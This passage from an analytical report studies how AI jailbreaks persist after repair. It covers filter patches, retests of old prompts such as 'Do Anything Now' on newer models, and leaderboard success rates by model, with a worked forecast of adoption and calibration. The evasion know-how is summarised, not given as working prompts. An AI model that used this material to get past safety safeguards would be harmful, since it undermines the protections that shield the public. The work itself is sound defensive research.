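for the variant. The 48% is probably too high for someone who makes only small changes, since a filter that catches one wording will tend to catch similar ones. Twenty blocked requests also give the developer more chances to notice the account.

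Peng and colleagues designed the variants themselves, so the results don't show how well the filter would work against people who study it and look for gaps. The filter refused only slightly more harmless messages after training, but the researchers took both the training and the test messages from WildChat, and they acknowledge that this probably made the result look better. They also caution that fast repair is not enough if a single answer can cause great harm. A developer can accept a few phishing emails getting through before the filter is repaired, but not a working design for a weapon.

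Some researchers are trying to repair the model itself instead of adding filters. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed jailbreak failures, each with the prompt and the model's harmful answer, so that people can test whether such repairs work and whether they damage the model's behaviour on similar prompts. A repair that covers more variants of a jailbreak is also likely to affect more harmless requests that resemble them, as with Fable 5's coding requests.

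### Old jailbreaks on newer models

Companies rarely announce which jailbreaks they have repaired, so evidence about longer periods comes mostly from researchers who run old jailbreaks on successive versions of a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models 100 sensitive questions, first plainly and then with the jailbreak that had the most votes on JailbreakChat.

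| Model | Version | Answered plainly | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | June 2023 | 8% | 96% |

GPT-4 became more cautious in general, which accounts for part of the fall. The increase in answers due to the jailbreak itself fell from 57 percentage points to 26. On GPT-3.5 the jailbreak worked almost as well as before, and the difference of four questions could easily be chance. Although the jailbreak was public and the same company ran both models, it lost most of its effect only on GPT-4.

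Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks from the main online communities stopped working well on that year's November version of GPT-3.5. The model refused even to answer 1 + 1 when the researchers put it inside the old prompts. OpenAI had apparently added a safeguard that recognised the text of the jailbreak rather than the harmful request. Such a safeguard could stop everyone who copies a prompt word for word, but it would be easier to evade with new wording. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

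People had already responded to earlier blocks by rewriting their prompts. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023), the newest version of "Do Anything Now" worked in all 200 attempts. Older versions succeeded less often, which the paper attributes to OpenAI's efforts to ban them. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) found that hand-written jailbreaks became less effective over the three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, but a program that wrote new prompts for each version kept a success rate above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its tests every two weeks, and all but one of the attacks became less effective on GPT-3.5. The exception was a method that revises its prompt in response to the model. Results on GPT-4 were more stable.

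How fast a jailbreak loses its effect depends on whether it is a fixed prompt or a method for generating new ones. A copied prompt can lose most of its effect within months, as happened on GPT-3.5 between June and November 2023. A program that adapts its prompts to each new version of a model may never become clearly less effective, although fewer people can use one.

Newer versions are not always harder to jailbreak. *Robustness Over Time* found that the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 was easier to jailbreak than the November 2023 version. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. But some small models did better than larger ones only because they couldn't follow the more complicated jailbreaks and gave useless answers.

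*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on recent models. Fixed templates almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Attacks that rely on persuasion or adapt to the model's replies accounted for 94% of the successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5. Among the attacks tried on all three models, the success rate was highest against the newer Fable 5.1, at 8.19% compared with 2.72% for Fable 5. A repair may not carry over to a developer's next model, so it needs to be tested again there.

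*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a retest by Anthropic researchers that is closer to the situation after a repair. They tried 28 jailbreaks, many from the company's bug-bounty programme and outside testers, on three Claude models with Anthropic's latest biology classifier. Most almost never got past it. The main exception, an automated attack that the researchers had newly optimised against Anthropic's classifiers, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time. One older prompt also reached 84% on two of the models. The researchers tested each jailbreak on only 25 harmful questions, so even one that failed every time could have a true evasion rate of up to about 12%.

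### What a successful jailbreak still provides

Repairs push people towards longer and more elaborate jailbreaks, which can make a model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance under the jailbreaks, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. In the formula above, *u* would be about 0.67 for Haiku and 0.92 for Opus. The losses were larger with jailbreaks that added more text and on questions that required reasoning rather than recall.

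These figures may overstate how much an ordinary user would get from a jailbroken model, because the researchers tried ten ways of asking with each jailbreak and kept the best result. Answering exam questions is also easier than carrying out a long task. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. But when a strong model is answering questions, its developer can't count on a jailbreak to make the answers worse.

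The study also found that Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, even when jailbroken, outperformed an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. After a repair, an attacker who needs the best available answers therefore has a reason to keep trying to jailbreak the strongest model instead of moving to a weaker one.

### The same techniques at other companies

A repair at one company does not protect other companies' models, and FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 shows how much the success of the same techniques can vary between them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind the leaderboard, describes 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them public, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

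| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

About 77% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Public techniques remain usable on some leading models long after other companies have learned to stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI had been building layered safeguards for more than a year before the tests, which also found no universal jailbreaks of their previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The June repair of Fable 5 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its result.

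Timm and colleagues adapted the public techniques instead of copying prompts word for word, because they expected companies to have blocked widely circulated prompts. They didn't test this assumption, but the history of GPT-3.5 supports it. The leaderboard is therefore evidence that the techniques behind disclosed jailbreaks still work, but much weaker evidence that any particular published prompt does.

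A model that scores zero on the leaderboard may still be vulnerable. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that works could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300,000 of the possible combinations. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and their automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful answers in a human-checked sample. The costs apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices.

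Two versions of Grok show how uneven repair can be within one company. An expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3. If SpaceXAI made a deliberate repair, it covered only biological weapons, and similar techniques still worked in the other domains.

Other testers have also found wide differences between models. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports success rates across 15 models of 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts, and 7.89% to 88.30% when the attacker could continue the conversation. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but this matters less for comparisons between models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, Davies says testers broke every system they tried, although the time needed to break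 some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months. Investment in safeguards explained the improvement better than the models' capability did, since capability scores correlated only weakly with resistance (R² = 0.097).

None of these tests shows how many people move to Grok or Gemini after Claude refuses a request. Someone with a serious purpose may well do so, especially since a search for some of the building blocks takes about 15 minutes, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Curious users may lose interest.

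### Copies that no repair can reach

The comparison with unpatched machines best fits open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. A developer can release a safer version, but it can't change the copies people already have or require users to run a classifier. Users can also directly alter how the model produces its answers, which a hosted service doesn't allow.

FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests. They also chose open-weight models to rate those requests, because proprietary models frequently refused. A malicious user could choose open-weight models for the same reason.

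Misuse after a repair could last longer than it does in software. The owner of an unpatched server is the potential victim, so they have a reason to install the patch eventually. Someone who keeps an old model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one unless the new model is much more capable. But a person who can alter the model doesn't need a particular jailbreak, so misuse of old copies could continue for years while use of any one published prompt dies out.

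The software pattern that fits best is a fast drop on a well-defended service and a long tail elsewhere. Let *h* be the share of a jailbreak's successful uses that occur on the repaired service, *f* the share of those that the repair stops, and *m* the share of the stopped uses that people then carry out on another model. The share of all successful uses that remains is

1 − *hf*(1 − *m*)

If *h* is 80%, *f* is 95% and *m* is 25%, then 43% of all successful uses remain, although only 5% of those on the repaired service do. A developer forecasting use on its own service needs only *f*, which it can test. A government concerned with the total also needs *h* and *m*, and nobody has published measurements of either.

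## A worked estimate for a newly disclosed jailbreak

Suppose a researcher publishes the full wording of a jailbreak that works on a popular hosted chatbot. The developer wants to forecast how many times people will succeed with it over the next year, excluding the finder and other testers. It needs to estimate the chance that outsiders will adopt the jailbreak and how many successes they will have if they do. Only the first row of the table comes from real data.

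| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disclosed items that outsiders use | 1.3% | Garrity's figure for software flaws found with AI |
| Weight of that figure | 20 observations | Assumed |
| Earlier jailbreaks found in the developer's logs | 6 of 40 | Assumed |
| Successful attempts per day at first, if adopted | 200 | Assumed |
| Time for attempts to halve | 10 days | Assumed |
| Date of the repair | Day 14 | Assumed |
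| Share of successful attempts that the repair stops | 99% | Assumed, in line with Anthropic's claim for Fable 5 |

### The chance of adoption

The 1.3% comes from Garrity's count, in which 14 of 1,061 software flaws were exploited. Jailbreaks differ too much from software flaws for each flaw to carry as much weight as a jailbreak. If each did, the developer's own data, six adopted jailbreaks out of 40, would raise the estimate only to 20 / 1,101, or 1.8%.

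Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use an old trial to help interpret a new one. They often use the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which describes uncertainty about a proportion as if one had already seen *a* cases where the event happened and *b* where it didn't. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*). *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for dose-finding trials, treats the distribution as worth *a* + *b* observations.

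*A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a simple way to reduce the weight of old data, which is to multiply *a* and *b* by the same fraction. Multiplying 14 and 1,047 by 20 / 1,061 gives Beta(0.26, 19.74). The mean is still 1.3%, but it now counts as only 20 observations. Adding the 6 adopted and 34 unadopted jailbreaks gives Beta(6.26, 53.74), whose mean is

6.26 / 60 ≈ 10.4%

The developer's 40 cases get two-thirds of the weight in the estimate, so even this small amount of direct evidence counts more than the software figure. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% range of about 4% to 19%.

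The weight of 20 is a judgement, and it affects the answer. A weight of 5 would give 13.5%, and a weight of 100 would give 5.2%. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a limit on how much weight old data can deserve, however large the old dataset is. For a single proportion the limit is approximately

1 / (2*D*)

where *D* measures how much the old and new sources differ (their average Kullback–Leibler divergence per observation). By this formula, 20 is about right if the true adoption rate for jailbreaks is 5%. If the true rate is 10%, the limit is only about four to eight observations, and the estimate rises to about 13%. The developer can't calculate *D* exactly, because it would need to know the adoption rate it is trying to estimate. But the formula does suggest that 20 is more likely to be too much weight than too little.

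The choice of software base rate matters less once there are 40 direct cases. A developer that can search its own logs could reasonably start from the 6% sensor rate instead of 1.3%, which would raise the final estimate from 10.4% to 12%.

How the developer chose the 40 jailbreaks matters more. A list like the 666 prompts from public social platforms that *JailbreakHunter* compares with chat logs would overstate the adoption rate, because people were already sharing those prompts. The 40 should include every jailbreak disclosed over some period, including the ones nobody talked about.

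### Successful uses after adoption

If outsiders adopt the jailbreak, assume that they succeed 200 times a day at first and that this rate halves every 10 days. With *a* for the starting rate and *H* for the halving time, the rate on day *t* is

*a* × 2^(−*t*/*H*)

Adding up this rate from day 0 to the repair on day *R* means finding the area under the curve, which is

before repair = (*aH* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*R*/*H*))

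Here *aH* / ln 2 is 200 × 10 / 0.693, or about 2,885, the total if the developer never repaired the jailbreak. By day 14, 62.1% of those successes have already happened, so the number before the repair is about 1,792. (A spreadsheet that applies each day's opening rate to the whole day gives about 1,855.)

The remaining 37.9% would come after day 14. If the repair stops a share *b* of them, the number left is

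after repair = (*aH* / ln 2) × 2^(−*R*/*H*) × (1 − *b*)

With *b* = 99%, this is about 11, for a total of about 1,803.

The total depends much more on when the repair is released than on how good it is. A repair on day 14 that stopped 90% of successful attempts would leave about 1,901 in all, while the 99% repair on day 7 would leave about 1,127. A developer with a decent repair ready in the first week should therefore usually release it rather than spend another week improving it, provided it doesn't block too many harmless requests.

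The assumed halving time is a smaller problem than the starting rate. If interest in the jailbreak never faded, there would be 2,800 successes in the first 14 days, about 56% more than in the main calculation, and two a day after that. Every figure in the estimate is proportional to the starting rate, and the software data provide no value for it.

### The expected total and the likeliest outcome

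Multiplying the chance of adoption by the number of successes gives

0.104 × 1,803 ≈ 188

In this simple model, there is a 90% chance that outsiders will have no successes and a 10% chance that they will have about 1,800, so the developer should not expect to see anything close to 188. That figure is still useful for comparing this jailbreak with others or for planning across many disclosures.

Use also varies a lot between adopted jailbreaks, so the 200 successes a day should be an average over rarely used and popular ones. Suppose that nine in ten adopted jailbreaks start at 10 successes a day and the tenth starts at 1,910. The average is still 200 and the expected total is still 188, but there is about a 9% chance of roughly 90 successes and a 1% chance of more than 17,000. A developer that planned for 1,800 would overestimate the total in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

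The result also depends heavily on having those 40 earlier cases. Without them, the developer would have to use a software rate directly. The expected total would then be about 4 at Google's rate of 0.23%, 23 at the 1.3% rate for AI-found flaws, and 108 at the 6% rate from sensor data. These totals differ by a factor of 26 even though every assumption about the jailbreak is the same.

### Sixty jailbreaks instead of one

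A developer may care less about one jailbreak than about whether outsiders will adopt any of those disclosed this year. Assume there are 60. If each has the same chance *p* of adoption and the outcomes are independent, the chance that outsiders adopt at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁰

Many of the 60 jailbreaks would probably be variants of each other. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) lists six recurring strategies from the 131 jailbreak families that Shen and colleagues found, including fictional settings and claims to be exempt from the normal rules. Variants may become popular together if a well-known forum promotes their shared approach, or fail together if one filter catches them all. In the extreme case, if the 60 jailbreaks formed ten families of six and outsiders adopted either all or none of each family, the exponent would fall from 60 to 10.

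| Chance of adoption for each | Expected adoptions among 60 | At least one, if independent | At least one, in ten all-or-none families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 0.14 | 13% | 2% |
| 1.3% | 0.78 | 54% | 12% |
| 6% | 3.6 | 98% | 46% |

The expected number of adoptions is the same in both cases. With families, a year with no adoptions is more likely, but a year with any adoptions has at least six.

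Variants can also compete, which has the opposite effect. If users always settle on exactly one of the 60, the average adoption rate is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, but the chance that at least one is adopted is 100%. Treating the 60 as independent at that rate would put that chance at only 64%.

Uncertainty about the base rate has much the same effect as shared variants, because an estimate that is too high is too high for all 60 jailbreaks at once. Even if the jailbreaks have nothing in common, 54% is too high a forecast for the chance of at least one adoption. Replacing the fixed 1.3% rate with the full Beta(0.26, 19.74) distribution lowers that chance to 31%, because the distribution gives considerable weight to rates far below 1.3%, at which outsiders would probably adopt none of the 60.

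### Errors in the estimate

One error is to read the 10.4% as a share of conversations instead of a share of jailbreaks. This can be hard to spot in a long spreadsheet, but one can test for it by doubling the service's ordinary traffic while leaving the jailbreak and its users unchanged. If the forecast doubles too, someone has multiplied a share of jailbreaks by a number of conversations.

Some of the six jailbreaks in the logs may have had no users except testers. If two of them did, the estimate falls from 10.4% to 4.26 / 60, or 7.1%. Testers probably make a cluster of attempts soon after disclosure, often with standard sets of harmful questions, and stop when they have their answer. Removing testers' accounts is better than applying a standard discount for testing, because testers don't all behave alike. When Creo and colleagues compared their datasets, some of the largest differences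 were between the two DEF CON contests. One contest's conversations were noticeably longer than the other's (Cliff's delta of −0.45).

People can use a jailbreak without being detected, so treating undetected jailbreaks as unused would be the opposite error. Readers could make this error from the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, but Garrity's figure covers only confirmed exploitation. If the developer's log search finds 60% of adopted jailbreaks, the six it found suggest that outsiders adopted about ten of the 40, and the estimate rises to 10.26 / 60, or 17.1%.

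To measure how much a search misses, the developer can plant known jailbreaks and reworded copies in a test log and count how many the search finds. A jump in "first uses" just after the developer improves its search also suggests that the old search was missing some. A search can miss some types of jailbreak more than others. Jacobs and colleagues warn that pooling several sources of attack data doesn't guarantee equal coverage of all types of flaw. Similarly, a log search for fixed wording would find copied prompts more reliably than techniques that each user adapts, so the adapted techniques would look less popular than they are.

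The calculation also uses a smooth curve, whereas software attacks typically come in bursts. The curve averages 128 successes a day over the 14 days before the repair. If users acted independently at a steady rate, nearly all daily counts would be between about 105 and 151. Several days with no successes followed by a day with 900 would show that the curve is wrong, even if its two-week total is right.

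Bursts also make the value of a repair much less predictable. The repair on day 14 prevents none of the 2,885 potential successes if they all come on day 3, but about 2,856 if they all come on day 20. A quiet first week is therefore not a good reason for a developer to postpone the repair.

Finally, publishing the technique lets people copy it, and publishing an estimate could draw attention to the jailbreak or prompt the developer to act sooner. Suppose the developer responds to the 10.4% forecast by moving the repair from day 14 to day 2. The number of successes after adoption falls from about 1,803 to 399, and the expected total from 188 to 42. The original expected total would then look much too high, although it may have been accurate for the repair plan at the time.

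One sign of this problem is a change in attempts or repair dates just after a forecast becomes public. To avoid it, forecasters can state the repair date they assume and keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known. Comparing fully published jailbreaks with ones whose finders withheld the wording would also help. However, finders probably withhold the most dangerous ones, so the two groups would differ in other ways.

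### When one success could be catastrophic

An expected count treats 100 successes as a hundred times as bad as one. This is reasonable for phishing emails, but not if a single answer could help somebody kill thousands of people. In such cases the developer needs the chance of at least one harmful outcome. If each success has a chance *q* of leading to a catastrophe, *N* is the number of successes after adoption, and the successes are independent, that chance is

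*p* × (1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*)

Assume first that *q* is 1 in 10,000. The chance of a catastrophe is about 2.6% with no repair, 1.7% with the repair on day 14, and 0.03% with the same repair from the first day. The risk falls almost in proportion to the number of successes, so the expected count is still a good guide to the risk.

Now assume that any success would be catastrophic, so *q* is 1. The repair on day 14 makes no difference, because outsiders who adopt the jailbreak will almost certainly have succeeded before then. Even the 99% repair from the first day leaves about 29 successes after adoption, so the chance of a catastrophe stays at 10.4%. To lower it to about 1%, the repair would have to stop 99.996% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, from the start. The expected count is therefore the wrong target when *N* × *q* is around 1 or more, because a repair can reduce it by 99%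 and leave almost all of the danger.

Software data suggest that attackers exploit severe flaws more often than others. Help Net Security reports that Google rated 75 of the 141 flaws exploited in the first eight months of 2026 as high risk, compared with 28 of 127 in 2025. According to ITPro, about 3% of all disclosed flaws are high risk. These figures imply that attackers used roughly 4% of high-risk flaws and 0.1% of the rest. The difference may be smaller if Google raises some ratings after it sees an attack. Still, it would be a mistake to reassure people about an unusually dangerous jailbreak by quoting the 0.23% average for all flaws.

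We can learn very little from the same data about how much damage follows, because they count flaws and detected attacks, not losses. A flaw can do serious harm without being exploited widely. Most of the exploited flaws in the Cyentia Institute's data were exploited at very few organisations. Hardly anybody used some of these flaws, but a skilled group may have used others against a few valuable targets. In the BeyondTrust case, Google saw only six groups of attackers in the first week, but attackers exploiting the flaw stole data and installed malicious software.

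The developer's own history is also too short to show how often an adopted jailbreak leads to a catastrophe. If none of its six adopted jailbreaks did, the true share could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Nobody believes it is that high, but that is because such attacks are known to be hard, not because of these six cases.

A developer can learn more about one part of the risk by testing the model directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the chance that each test request produces a harmful answer, even for requests the model nearly always refuses. Its method extrapolates from the ten most successful requests in a small test to the most successful one in a much larger set. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

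*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes a similar forecast, but its test used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases of each. If paraphrases of the same request were in both the test set and the set to predict, the forecast was easier than one for new kinds of request.

With these methods, a developer could find that a dangerous answer is likely to appear in a million attempts even if it never appeared in a thousand. But the methods don't predict whether anyone will make those attempts, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's replies. For the most dangerous requests, the developer is safer assuming that somebody will try and concentrating on whether any attempt could succeed.

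### Checking the forecast later

The developer can check the forecast only if it records the details beforehand, including the probability, the period it covers, the assumed repair date, and the rule for deciding whether outsiders have adopted a jailbreak. For example, the rule might be that at least three accounts with no known link to testers used it within a year. The developer should also keep the log search the same, or rerun the improved version on old logs where they still exist.

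Whether or not outsiders adopt the jailbreak, that single outcome is little evidence for or against a 10.4% forecast. With many forecasts, the developer can check whether they are calibrated, meaning that outsiders adopt about 10% of the jailbreaks given a 10% forecast. If the developer gives 60 independent jailbreaks a 10.4% chance each, it should expect about six adoptions, and anything from two to 11 would be unsurprising. Four adoptions would be consistent with a true rate of 10.4% or 6%, but if the true rate were 1.3%, the chance of four or more would be less than 1%.

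Forecasts that give every jailbreak the average rate can be perfectly calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose which to repair first. The Brier score, or average squared error, rewards both calibration and separating likely cases from unlikely ones. In this invented example, outsiders adopt one of five jailbreaks.

| Jailbreak | Forecast | Adopted? | Squared error | Squared error of a flat 10.4% |
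|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | No | 0.0004 | 0.011 |
| B | 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0.011 |
| C | 10% | No | 0.0100 | 0.011 |
| D | 10% | No | 0.0100 | 0.011 |
| E | 40% | Yes | 0.3600 | 0.802 |
| Average | | | 0.077 | 0.169 |

A lower score is better, so the individual forecasts did better than the flat rate. But if nobody had adopted jailbreak E, the individual forecasts would have scored 0.037 and the flat rate 0.011, which would have reversed the result. Five cases are far too few to show which method is better.

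The Brier score also barely penalizes overconfidence about rare events. If outsiders adopt 1.3% of jailbreaks, a forecaster who always says 1.3% will score 0.0128, and one who always says 0% will score 0.0130. A logarithmic score is more suitable for catastrophic outcomes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

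The forecast of volume needs a separate check that uses only the jailbreaks outsiders adopted. Jones and colleagues compare the logarithms of predicted and actual values, which suits quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. If the developer predicts 1,800 successes, the error on this scale is the same size whether the actual number is 180 or 18,000. They also count how often forecasts are too low, because underestimates give developers a false sense of security. Their main method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and a simpler one did so 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time.

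If 10.4% of disclosed jailbreaks are adopted, as assumed, 60 disclosures would give the developer only about six adopted jailbreaks to test its volume forecast against. If use is as uneven as in the earlier example, there is about an even chance that none of the six would be popular. The developer would then conclude that 200 a day was far too high and lower its forecast, which would leave it too low for the next popular jailbreak.
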